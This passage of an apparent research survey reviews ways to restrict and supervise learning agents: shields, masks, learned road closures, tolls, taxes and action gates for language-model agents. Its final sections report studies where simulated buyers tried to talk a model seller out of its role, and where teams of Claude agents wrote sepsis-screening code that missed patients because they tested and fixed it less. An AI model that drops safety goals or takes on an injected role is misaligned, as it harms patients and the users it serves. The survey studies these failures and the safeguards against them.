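When a filter replaces an action, the designer must choose whether the agent learns from the action it proposed or the one that took place. Suppose a filter makes a robot wait whenever it tries to enter an occupied aisle. If the program credits "enter" with the reward for waiting, the two actions look equally good, and the robot has no reason to stop trying to enter. Crediting "wait" avoids this but does not suit every algorithm (see the first section).

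Krasowski and colleagues tested both on the drone. Crediting the executed action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. They suggest that replacement alters the action more, so the recorded action is less likely to be one the agent would have chosen. The decline was clearest with PPO, an algorithm that relies on data from its current policy. They advise crediting the executed action only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's data.

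### When the shield comes off

An agent that always trains with a shield may not learn to act safely on its own. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this by training agents in a simulated game with and without shields, then running each finished policy for 1,000 games in both conditions. When tested with a shield, all the agents performed about equally well. When tested without one, the agent that had trained unshielded did best, because it had learned from violations that shields had prevented the other agents from committing.

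Penalizing agents for blocked actions did not solve this. Some of the shielded agents lost 100 points each time the shield stopped them, but on their own they were still worse at avoiding violations than the agent trained without a shield. Similarly, the recovery-based shield described above kept the system safe at the end of training, but the policy was unsafe without it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* found that agents whose shield was suddenly removed had relied on it too heavily. Such reliance matters for any supervisor that might fail, lose contact with its agents or be switched off to save money. The paper proposes phasing the shield out by applying it with a falling probability, so that agents sometimes experience the bad result of a forbidden action. The shield no longer guarantees safety during this transition, which is acceptable in a simulator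 but much less so among real robots.

### Rules that keep the best policy within reach

A ban can also stop an agent from discovering the best policy. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of every action in every state, and it is proven to find the best policy only if the agent keeps trying each action in each state. If a supervisor always forbids an action in some state, the agent never learns that action's value there.

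*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) examines when a supervisor can enforce a rule without this loss. The supervisor, which builds on Ramadge and Wonham's control theory, uses the sequence of actions that led to a state, so it may forbid an action after one sequence and allow it in the same state after another. Chen proves that the agent can still learn the true value of every action if and only if the rule *covers* the environment, meaning that for each non-goal state *s* and each action *a*, there is a permitted sequence that leads to *s* and after which *a* is also permitted.

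One example is a robot that is not allowed to move right twice in a row, perhaps because of a faulty motor. It starts in the top left corner of a 4 by 4 grid. If it moves right into the next cell, it cannot move right again. But if it reaches that cell by going down, right and up, it can. Similar detours work elsewhere in the grid, so the rule covers the environment. The rule "move right only immediately after moving down" does not cover it, because no downward move ends in the top row, so the robot can never try moving right there.

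The result guarantees only that the restriction preserves what the agent can learn. The best unrestricted policy might itself break the rule, for instance by moving right twice. A typical safety rule can never meet the condition, because if it forbids driving into an occupied aisle however the robot got there, no permitted sequence includes that action. Such rules should instead leave the best *safe* policy available. A maximally permissive shield over joint actions ensures this, because it removes only behaviour from which safety can no longer be guaranteed.

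Chen's test also requires a known, deterministic environment and a supervisor that can disable every action. Other learning agents would violate the assumption that the environment is deterministic, so the result does not apply directly to groups of agents.

### Blocking an action and penalising the attempt

A penalty encourages an agent to change its behavior, and a restriction prevents harm while it learns, so many designers use both. In the drone experiments, Krasowski and colleagues subtracted a constant from the reward whenever the filter intervened. For both replacement and projection, this gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions of the training schemes they tried. The agents also earned more on average than unrestricted agents.

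The penalty solves the credit problem described above, because trying to enter the aisle now scores worse than waiting. It does not improve safety while the filter is working. With a mask, the agent cannot try to enter, so there is nothing to penalise. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a constant penalty might need careful tuning in other tasks, or might fail if the agent finds an unintended way to avoid it.

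Designers can also combine action limits with penalties. Raman and colleagues let a supervisor disable forbidden sequences of actions and use large negative rewards for forbidden sequences of states. In their simulated example, the agent learned to complete its task optimally every time, but only the rules about actions had a hard guarantee. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* uses the two methods at different stages, tuning a penalty during training and adding a projection filter when the finished controller runs.

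## Welfare experiments: learned restrictions compared with tolls and taxes

A supervisor that wants to raise social welfare often cannot predict how the agents will respond to a ban. It can still use reinforcement learning, as the agents do, to try out restrictions, observe the results and keep the restrictions that raise welfare.

### A supervisor that learns what to forbid

Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues built such a supervisor in *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*. It relies on what it can observe from outside and has no information about the agents' goals or learning methods.

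- **Observation:** the state of the environment and what the agent in question currently observes.
- **Action:** a non-empty set of permitted actions for that agent. With ten actions, there are 1,023 such sets.
- **Reward:** a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the whole system is doing.

Agents that observe the same thing at the same moment receive the same restriction. The supervisor revises its policy only between time steps.

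For this supervisor, the agents are part of the environment. If it permits the sets R in state s, the next state follows the distribution

δ′(s, R) = δ(s, π(σ(s), R)),

where σ gives the agents' observations, π their policies and δ the environment's own transition function. If the agents have stopped learning, π is fixed and the supervisor faces an ordinary single-agent problem. While they are still learning, π keeps changing and the supervisor faces the moving target problem. So do the agents, since each new rule changes what is best for them. Oesterle adds in the 2024 thesis that a new rule may cause chaotic behaviour at first. The supervisor has to wait for the agents to settle before it can judge the rule, so it gets few useful observations.

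### The Dining Diplomats

Oesterle and colleagues tested the supervisor on a coordination game in which diplomats sit in a circle. At each step, every diplomat plays one of k cards and sees only its own card and those of its two neighbours. The system succeeds when everyone plays the same card. A diplomat can receive either a *local* reward for matching both neighbours or a *group* reward given only when everyone matches.

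The experiment compared three arrangements, each with ten runs of 5 million steps. In the first, the diplomats had no supervisor and received the local reward. In the other two, a supervisor learned from the group reward, and the diplomats received either the group reward or the local one.

| Diplomats | Cards | No supervisor | Supervisor, group reward for diplomats | Supervisor, local reward for diplomats |
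|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 3 | Good, not perfect | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| **10** | 5 | Struggled | Good | Good |
| **15** | 7 | Never succeeded | About half as good as with local reward | Best of the three |
| **20** | 10 | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | Succeeded in more than 15–20% of steps in four of ten runs |

In the largest game, the supervisor forbade about half the cards and left the rest to the diplomats. Oesterle and colleagues conclude that combining the supervisor's overview with the agents' local knowledge works better than either full control or no control.

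The experiment shows the value of a good local reward, but it does not show that restrictions work better than commands. The two supervised arrangements differ only in what the diplomats are rewarded for. Even under "full control", where everyone receives the group reward, the supervisor could leave the diplomats a choice, and with 15 diplomats it did.

A designer could also solve every version by hand by having the supervisor permit only card 1. Everybody then plays card 1, and the system succeeds at every step. The learning supervisor had trouble finding this solution because the group reward is rare. If 20 diplomats choose among ten cards at random, they all match about once in 10¹⁹ steps. Diplomats with a local reward probably helped by forming matching groups, which made a full match likely enough for the supervisor to learn from.

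Oesterle and colleagues also tried to make the supervisor use as few restrictions as possible by subtracting a penalty for each one. The supervisor then dropped nearly all restrictions early in training, and in many runs it never earned any reward, even in small games. Penalizing restrictions can thus keep a supervisor from discovering which ones work.

Every diplomat in the game gains when all cards match, so their interests do not conflict. The game therefore provides little evidence about agents that profit at one another's expense.

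### Learned road closures and the DRAMA software

Programs for multi-agent learning usually represent restrictions as action masks, which mark each action as allowed or forbidden. This is clumsy for a video game such as *Dota 2*, with more than 1.8 million actions, and impossible for continuous actions such as steering angles. *DRAMA at the PettingZoo* presents software that removes this limit. It extends PettingZoo, a widely used programming library for multi-agent environments, and treats the supervisor as another player. Before an agent moves, the software gets a restriction from the supervisor and attaches it to the agent's observation. A restriction can be a list of actions or a set of permitted intervals.

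Oesterle's thesis describes three tests of DRAMA. One uses the two-producer market from the earlier section on self-interested agents. The supervisor watches until both firms' output settles, uses that output to estimate the price and cost parameters, and then bans a range of quantities. Both firms' profits then jump. This shows that a supervisor can infer some missing information from behaviour, although here it already knew the form of the profit function.

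In the navigation test, a single agent crosses a field of 15 by 15 units in steps of length 1, choosing a direction at each step. Seven randomly placed obstacles stand in the way, and the agent cannot sense them. In one condition it learns without help. In the other, DRAMA computes which directions would cause a collision and replaces a forbidden choice with the nearest permitted one. The supervisor did not learn here either. The restricted agent reached its goal much more often, though it still took long detours, while the unrestricted agent frequently got stuck against an obstacle. As in many shield experiments, the restriction also gave the agent information that the unrestricted one lacked, so the test does not separate the effect of restricting actions from the effect of the extra information.

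In the third test, the supervisor learns which roads to close. The network has four junctions and five roads, and the average trip takes about 17 time steps when all roads are open. The supervisor observes current travel times, can close any combination of roads as long as one route stays open, and is rewarded for shorter trips. Over 500,000 training steps, it learns to close the middle road. Drivers then split about evenly between the two remaining routes, and the average trip time falls to about 15 steps, the best possible for this network.

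The supervisor thus rediscovered Braess's paradox from traffic data alone. But in such a small network, a planner could have tried every combination. The drivers also used a fixed rule, always taking the route that was currently shortest, so the supervisor did not have to adapt to changes in how they chose routes.

Chen and Heydari (2024) found in *Adaptive Network Intervention for Complex Systems* that this is harder when agents adapt. Their agents play the *Prisoner's Dilemma* with their neighbours in a network. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Agents may copy a neighbour that earned more. A supervisor controls who may interact with whom, and can add or remove one link per step.

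With 20 agents, the learning supervisor achieved higher welfare than a simpler learner or random changes did. In one example with moderate copying, it protected 10 of the 13 initial cooperators by separating them from defectors. When agents copied at every opportunity, defection spread faster than the supervisor could contain it by changing one link per step, and every agent was defecting by the middle of the game. Some of the welfare improvement may come from having fewer links, because with the payoffs used, every link lowers the agents' total payoff, even one between two cooperators.

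A supervisor can also restrict the agents' access to customers. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) models an online platform that sees the sellers' prices and learns which sellers to display. The sellers are reinforcement learners that may end up keeping prices high. The platform aims to maximise what buyers gain, so unlike the supervisor of the two producers, it considers people other than the agents.

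### Closing roads or charging tolls

The most direct comparison of restrictions with payments is in chapter 9 of Oesterle's thesis, which Oesterle, Grams and colleagues (2024) also published as *RAISE the Bar*. It compares road closures with *Δ-tolling*, a method from 2017 that adjusts the toll on every road to current traffic. The travel time on a road with f cars is

l(f) = a + b(f/c)ᵈ,

where a is the time on an empty road, c its capacity, and b and d describe how quickly congestion builds up. At each step, the toll τ changes to

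τ_new = R · d · (l(f) − l(0)) + (1 − R) · τ_old.

The factor R, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the toll follows the traffic. The term d(l(f) − l(0)) equals f · l′(f), the total delay that one more car causes the others on that road. If a road takes 10 minutes when empty and 12 in current traffic, and d is 2, the toll approaches 4. Each driver picks the route that minimizes travel time plus v times the tolls, where v is how much the driver values money relative to time.

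The first test used a random network of 59 junctions. Closing one road and charging tolls each cut average travel time by about 3% compared with unrestricted traffic. The second used a family of larger networks based on Braess's paradox. Both methods helped again, and the best closures beat tolls by a few percentage points.

Tolls have a weakness in Braess networks because they never apply to the harmful link itself. That link takes the same time however many cars use it, so l(f) − l(0) is always zero, and so is the toll. Tolls can discourage drivers from using the link only through charges on the roads on either side.

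In the simple Braess network described earlier, when traffic splits evenly, the toll on each narrow road is worth half an hour to a driver with v = 1. The shortcut takes 1 hour and costs two tolls, while the ordinary route takes 1.5 hours and costs one, so this driver is indifferent between them. A driver who ignores tolls takes the shortcut and arrives half an hour before everybody else.

Oesterle measured this kind of inequality by fitting a straight line to travel time against v. A slope of zero means that a driver's attitude to money makes no difference to travel time. In the random network, the slope was −0.01 without a supervisor, 0.0 with the closure and 0.74 with tolls. A driver with v = 5 therefore needed about 3.7 more steps than one who ignored the tolls, on trips that averaged 16 to 18 steps. In some Braess networks, tolls lengthened the trips of drivers who cared a lot about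 money, and in others the trips of those who cared little.

This is evidence that tolls affect drivers unequally, but the slope is unlikely to detect unfairness in closures. Without tolls, v does not affect a driver's choice of route, so the slope should be close to zero whichever roads the supervisor closes. A closure can still be unfair to people who live beside the closed road, which the slope does not measure.

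Oesterle also added the tolls to the drivers' costs in the Braess networks, and tolling then performed much worse. This calculation is right if drivers never get the money back. For society as a whole, however, a toll is a transfer, and an authority could return it in equal shares. Travel times would still be unequal, because the refund would not shorten anyone's trip.

Three features of the experiment limit what it can show about learning agents.

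- The drivers did not learn. They followed a shortest-path rule, as in the DRAMA test.
- The supervisor did not have to find the closures in the Braess networks, because good ones were known beforehand. Δ-tolling started with no such knowledge and used only current traffic and the travel-time formula.
- Oesterle and colleagues selected the random network by searching for one in which closing a single road helps. They did not consider tolls or fairness in the selection, but the 3% gain is not what a closure would achieve in a typical network.

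The comparison therefore shows that a well-chosen closure can match a good toll, but not that a supervisor would find that closure as easily as it could set the toll.

Other studies have simulated learning drivers on Braess networks without comparing the two methods. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates commuters who learn by trial and error and start from two different places. Adding a link to the network raises the total cost for 200 commuters at equilibrium from 300 to 400. In simulations of this network and of the Amsterdam metro, commuters who learned faster gained more from new routes before the others adapted. A supervisor that keeps opening and closing roads could therefore favour fast learners, even though its rules are the same for everybody.

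Among reward-based methods, *D3C* (2020) let learning drivers compromise with one another. Ordinary learners settled at an average travel time 23% above the optimum, while those that could compromise came close to the optimum without any roads being closed.

### Supervisors that learn to tax

Research on supervisors that learn to set rewards is more advanced, especially on taxes. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a tax planner together with the agents it taxed. The agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses in a simulated world. They differ in building skill, and each weighs its after-tax income against its labour. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for every income bracket. The simulation then divides the revenue equally among the agents.

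The researchers compared the learned restrictions with a tax schedule from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. They tried many settings of the formula and used the best one.

| Agents | Gain in welfare, weighted towards low earners | Gain in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 8% | 12% |
| **10** | 2% | 8.6% |

In a much simpler economy where the formula is optimal, the planner learned nearly the same taxes. This suggests the planner's advantage in the larger world comes from effects the formula leaves out. For example, a higher rate on the second-highest bracket led the most skilled builder to buy less material. This lowered the incomes of the two least skilled agents, even though they earned too little to pay that rate.

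The agents also learned to avoid taxes. High earners shifted income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. The planner still did better overall, but the agents' tax avoidance confirms that learning agents exploit payment rules.

Zheng and colleagues dealt with the moving target problem by introducing difficulties gradually. At first the agents worked without labour costs or taxes. They then faced highly random tax rates, and the planner began to optimise only after they had learned to respond to many different rates. Training took about a billion samples. That is feasible in a simulator, but no government or platform could run so many trials on real people.

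The gains depend on the simulated world. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported that its learned tax policy scored 16% higher than the Saez tax on equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, the learned policy raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on how the researchers define welfare, and on the assumption that agents respond only in ways the simulation includes. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy.

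Later studies have not settled whether learned taxes beat the Saez formula. *LLM Economist* (2025) used a language model to set taxes and raised welfare by 93% over a US-style tax, but a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114%. In *TaxAgent* (2025), another language-model planner did better than the Saez tax in a different simulation. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) used the AI Economist's simulation, with agents that kept learning. Its planner achieved higher welfare than a rival method that increased equality but greatly reduced productivity.

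### Agents that learn to pay one another

Payments can also work without a central supervisor. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li et al., 2020) gives each agent a second neural network that decides how much to pay the others for their actions. Training repeats four steps.

1. The agents play a round, and each may pay the others.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own rewards and the payments it received.
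3. The agents play another round with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payments to increase its own reward in the new round, minus what it paid in the previous one.

The order matters because a payment has no useful effect until the recipient has learned from it. In a test called *Escape Room*, an agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but another agent has to pull a lever and loses 1 point for doing so. Two agents can therefore earn at most 9 points together. With three agents, two have to pull, so the maximum is 8. Agents that learned to pay came close to both maximums, while ordinary learners had negative totals. Agents that could pay but learned in the usual way succeeded only in some runs.

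A uniform restriction could not determine which agent pulls the lever, but payments can, because they make the worse job acceptable. Payments had the same effect in *Cleanup*, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. One agent specialised in cleaning, and the other collected the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they earned nearly as much as agents trained centrally to maximise their joint reward.

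However, an agent can also use payments to exploit others. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the paying agent got its partner to cooperate while defecting itself. Their combined reward was about −3, compared with −2 when both cooperate. Recipients in these experiments could not refuse a payment.

Some reward schemes have to stay in place to keep working, as do bans that agents would gain by breaking. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) trained a planner that sets incentives by predicting the agents' next learning step. In some games, cooperation was unstable once the planner stopped intervening.

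More recent work weakens two of Oesterle's objections to rewards, that the supervisor must know how agents value them and that it may need unlimited money. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), a planner that does not initially know the agents' preferences makes small random changes to the incentives and infers the preferences from the agents' responses. It makes these changes smaller over time. The paper proves that behaviour converges to the social optimum and that the average welfare loss and budget imbalance shrink towards zero. The proof assumes linear dynamics, quadratic costs and agents that play an equilibrium, so it does not extend to agents that learn in arbitrary ways. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves convergence for another class of problems, in which agents may have several equally good policies.

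Even crude payments sometimes improve welfare. The agent in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) can move fast and pollute, move slowly, or take a costly detour that reduces pollution. Without intervention, it learned to move fast. A fixed subsidy for the detour increased welfare and reduced pollution. The experiment compared the subsidy only with no intervention, not with the obvious alternative of banning the fast action. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) derived rewards from examples of good and bad group behaviour, and agents trained on those rewards exhausted shared resources less often.

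Tolls and taxes cannot change agents' behavior if the agents cannot respond to them. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* simulated a tax that made agents bear the cost of the harm they caused, but the tax did not by itself make their interactions safer. The simulated agents did not adapt, so this was a poor test of how a tax affects learning agents.

### The missing comparison

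No published study appears to compare learned restrictions with learned payments on the same learning agents, with equal information and training. Each of the main experiments lacks some part of this comparison.

| Experiment | Supervisor's method | Does the supervisor learn? | Do the agents learn? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dining Diplomats** | Restrictions | Yes | Yes | No supervisor; a different reward for the agents |
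| **Closing a road with DRAMA** | Restrictions | Yes | No | No supervisor |
| **Closures and Δ-tolling** | Restrictions or tolls | No; tolls follow a formula | No | Each other and no supervisor |
| **Network links** (Chen and Heydari) | Adding or removing links | Yes | By copying neighbours | Other ways of choosing links |
| **The AI Economist** | Taxes | Yes | Yes | Other taxes and no taxes |

Restrictions may be at a disadvantage in such a test. Rana, Oesterle and Brinkmann (2024) argue in *GOV-REK*, which searches automatically for extra rewards that help a team learn, that hard restrictions can get in the way when agents have to explore widely to find any reward. Extra rewards guide the agents and leave every action available. Oesterle, a co-author, is the main advocate of restrictions in this literature.

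The choice of task could also decide the result. Escape Room suits payments because the agents have to do different jobs, and a Braess network suits closures because closing a single link helps everyone. A fair test would need tasks of both kinds and would have to count the data each supervisor uses to find its rule. Oesterle's comparison avoided counting this data by starting with closures already known to work.

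## Experiments with managers and workers, including teams of language models

Designers of large systems often split control between a manager, which looks at the whole task and decides less often, and workers, which act at every step. Kryzhanovskiy, Glazyrina and colleagues (2025) describe the usual timing in *Reinforcement Networks*. The manager's instruction stays the same while the workers take several steps. The manager then receives a summary of their observations and rewards, and gives the next instruction. A manager can get workers to follow an instruction by rewarding them for doing so, or by allowing them only actions that fit it.

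### Managers that reward and managers that narrow

Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built a hierarchy in which each manager sets tasks for the managers below it and rewards them for completing those tasks, even if setting them was a mistake. For example, if a manager sends a robot to the north aisle when the parcel is in the south aisle, the robot still earns its reward, but the manager misses its own reward from the manager above it. Dayan and Hinton call this principle *reward hiding*. It lets workers learn simple tasks without understanding the overall task. In a small maze, the hierarchy eventually explored more efficiently than ordinary Q-learning.

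The designer still has to decide what counts as completing each task. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) avoids this by rewarding workers according to the manager's *advantage*, which measures how much better things went than the manager predicted. Suppose the manager predicts a total future reward of 10. The worker collects 3 over the next five steps, and the manager then predicts 9 more. Ignoring discounting, the advantage is 3 + 9 − 10 = 2, so the worker receives a reward of 0.4 for each of the five steps.

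Marzi and colleagues tested this with ten agents gathering food on a grid. An agent that eats food increases its own reward, while one that delivers food to a fixed location makes the episode last longer for all the agents. The table shows average returns over eight training runs.

| What the workers learn from | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager's advantage only** | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 |
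| **Advantage and their own reward from the environment** | 1,682 | 768 | 381 |
| **Their own reward only** | 565 | 446 | 375 |

On the hard version, workers did well only if they never received their own reward directly, and all the rival methods learned to maximise individual reward. Marzi and colleagues also prove that each layer's objective agrees with the agents' original one if the other layers stay fixed while it learns, but in the experiments all layers learned at the same time.

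Feudal learning is a form of reward shaping because workers can still take any action. It also requires a designer who controls what the workers learn from. The owner of a warehouse can do this for its robots, but the operator of an online marketplace cannot stop other people's bidding programs from pursuing their own profit.

Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell took the other approach in the late 1990s with *hierarchies of abstract machines*. The designer writes an incomplete program for the agent. Most of the program specifies the next action or calls a subprogram, but at marked choice points it lists several options, and the agent learns which one to take. A program for a warehouse robot might specify how to cross an aisle (wait until it is empty, enter, drive to the end) and let the robot learn which aisle to use.

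An abstract machine can make the learning problem much smaller. A robot with five actions has about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 steps. If the machine's program has three choice points with four options each, only 64 combinations remain. The robot can learn the best behaviour the program permits, but nothing better. Unlike a maximally permissive shield, an abstract machine also excludes safe behaviour that the designer considered useless. It guarantees safety only if everything the program permits is safe.

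### A supervisor that assigns every action

The most extreme restriction is to leave workers no choice. In *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems*, Aso-Mollar and Onaindia (2025) train a supervisor that chooses every agent's action. Six agents with five actions each have 15,625 joint actions, too many for most learning algorithms to handle well. The supervisor therefore chooses for one agent at a time, making six choices among five actions instead of one choice among 15,625. The environment advances only after every agent has an action.

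The combinations remain, because the supervisor has to keep track of what it has already assigned. In this example, each state of the environment has 3,906 possible partial lists of assignments. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia argue that neural networks handle many states better than many actions.

Aso-Mollar and Onaindia tested the method on three kinds of task, with five trained supervisors per task and 20 test runs for each. The best run on each task was optimal, but the averages were much worse. With four agents passing through a narrow corridor, the average score was −4.97, against a best possible 5. At a road junction with four cars, where a collision loses 10 points, the best run scored −0.34 and the average was −1,860. They suspect that the method works best when agents can act fairly independently, which is also when a supervisor is least necessary. They did not compare it with any other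 method.

If the supervisor assigns every action, the workers no longer learn, which removes the moving target problem. But the supervisor has to solve the entire task itself, without using what the workers know. A supervisor that only forbids unsafe actions can at worst waste the workers' time, even if it is badly trained.

### Control barrier functions for robots

Robots usually choose speeds and steering angles from a continuous range. *Control barrier functions* restrict such actions with an inequality. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive when state x is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The robot may take action u only if

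ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The robot may approach danger quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge it may not go any further. If the inequality always holds, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), which is always positive.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a shelf. If its distance is d, then h = d − 0.5. When it drives straight towards the shelf at speed v, h falls at rate v, so the inequality becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). If α is 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second from 2.5 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. If the worker proposes 1.5 metres per second there, a filter reduces the speed to 0.5, which is a case of projection.

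Continuous limits are also easier to divide among agents. If two robots drive towards each other from 3 metres apart and must stay 1 metre apart, their combined speed over the next second may be at most 2 metres per second. Each can keep to 1 metre per second without knowing what the other will do. Two robots at a narrow aisle cannot split permission to enter this way.

These examples assume that a robot can change its speed instantly. A heavy robot needs room to brake, so the designer must also subtract its stopping distance from h. A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, needs 1 metre to stop. Without this correction, the shield could let the robot get too close to stop in time, as can happen with a shield that looks only one step ahead.

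A barrier prevents collisions but does not get parcels delivered. Two robots that meet head-on in an aisle slow down and stay there. A manager can solve this by ordering one of them to back out. The barrier still checks every movement, so safety does not depend on the manager giving good orders. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the agents with barrier functions had no manager, so their collision-free record covers only the lower layer.

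### Tool lists and gates for language models

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a task, plans its steps and calls *tools*, such as a web search, a database or a command line. Designers can restrict it with a list of permitted tools, which works like an action mask. They can also add a gate that checks each proposed action before it takes effect.

*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug discovery system in which a supervisor divides a request between workers, whose roles each have a list of permitted tools. In strict mode, the software removes every other tool, so the worker that searches the literature cannot start a simulation that needs a lot of computing, regardless of its prompt. For long projects, the system also fixes the order of the stages and checks the data that passes between them. At important decisions, it pauses so that a scientist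 can approve the result, correct it or return to an earlier stage.

Cao and colleagues compared Mozi with Biomni, an agent that often writes its own analysis code, on 88 drug-discovery tasks. With the larger of two language models, Mozi answered 33 of 54 classification tasks correctly and Biomni answered 20. Mozi also answered 6 of 26 multiple-choice questions correctly, and Biomni answered 4. With the smaller model, their classification scores were nearly equal, at 25 for Mozi and 23 for Biomni.

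Cao and colleagues did not compare Mozi with and without its tool lists, so the advantage could come from its planning or its fixed workflows. Mozi's workers also sometimes kept repeating a failed call or invented tool parameters. A tool list cannot prevent either error, because it controls which tools a worker may call but not how the worker uses them.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, test a gate that approves, revises or blocks an action, or escalates it to a higher authority. In the main experiment, a language model acted as a seller facing 50 simulated buyers, who tried to get absurdly low prices, extract private data or talk the seller out of its role. The gate enforced five fixed rules, including a minimum price of 90 and a ban on phrases such as "credit card". If the seller offered less than 90, the gate changed the offer to 90 and checked it again.

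| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Deals without a violation | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 94% | 6% | 3.08 |
| **Rules in the prompt only** | 98% | 2% | 3.04 |
| **Check on the minimum price only** | 42% | 50% | 3.32 |
| **Gate that blocks but does not revise** | 0% | 60% | 8.54 |
| **Full gate** | 0% | 94% | 3.08 |

Putting the rules in the prompt did not help. The gate had no violations, which is unsurprising because a violation meant breaking one of the rules it enforced. The gain from revising offers is more informative. A gate that only blocked bad offers often left the seller stuck, while one that corrected them led to a valid deal in 94% of negotiations.

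ToolGuard, another system that turns written policies into code, also had no violations. In the same test, it reached valid deals in 92% of negotiations and the gate did so in 88%, but the difference was not significant. The results therefore support checking actions before they take effect more than they support this particular gate. Shi and colleagues did not test human review in these experiments, since they sent escalated actions to an automatic correction routine.

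### When nobody in the team is responsible

A gate checks one action at a time, but a team can cause harm through many actions that each look reasonable. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflict, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment measured which goal the agents would sacrifice.

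Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A team's behaviour is therefore hard to predict from how the same model behaves as a single agent or from how the team behaves on another task.

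Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else to solve. The coders kept to their own parts of the program. Compared with single agents, teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix it when they found that it missed patients. These differences statistically account for 84% of the sepsis gap but 16% of the gap in the news task. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so the behaviours may not be the cause.

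The table shows how much each change improved the safety score compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points and averaged over the models.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| **Group chat** | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| **Published safety specification** | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| **One coder responsible for safety** | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| **Specification and safety lead** | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| **Single agent in place of the team** | +24.1 | +12.4 |

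The project manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work and gave it to every coder. The specification did not lead the coders to test more or find more problems, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious. The safety lead had instructions to test the whole program and change any file necessary. Combining the specification with the safety lead was the most reliable approach, although with one model it closed only part of the gap in the news task.

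Neither measure restricted any agent's actions. Every coder could already edit files in the shared workspace, so the lead gained responsibility but no new technical access. The closest thing to a restriction was a review rule that stopped coders from finishing a subtask until a reviewer approved it. Such a rule adds little if the reviewer misses the problem or accepts it, and no version of it reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

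### When each agent serves a different user

The members of those teams shared a task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that work for different people and draw on the same limited resource. It compared teams in which each user has an agent with a single coordinator acting for everyone. The 77 scenarios included researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge code before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments, and groups ordering food or booking trips.

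Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments. In the computing task, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Larger teams were also more passive. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead to the computing teams. In one version, only the lead could start, stop or resize jobs, which restricted the other agents. In the other, the lead gave advice and the agents kept their tools. Both versions beat the team without a lead at every team size, so the improvement did not require taking away the other agents' tools. In teams of four and eight, leads explicitly told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator, which had no such instructions.

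The table shows results of measures in the other environments, with the figure for the unchanged team first.

| Environment and measure | Restricts or instructs | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code merging:** priority order for all, and a lead that drops the last item | Instructs | 81% → 97% | 78% → 97% |
| **Clinic:** stricter booking procedure | Instructs | 70.5% → 95.3% | 65.3% → 91.8% |
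| **Group orders:** house rules in every agent's prompt | Instructs | 44% → 58% | 37% → 61% |
| **Group orders:** only a lead may check out | Restricts | 45.5% → 47.4% | 30.3% → 29.4% |
| **Group orders:** no checkout with unread messages | Restricts | 45.5% → 73.1% | 30.3% → 62.3% |

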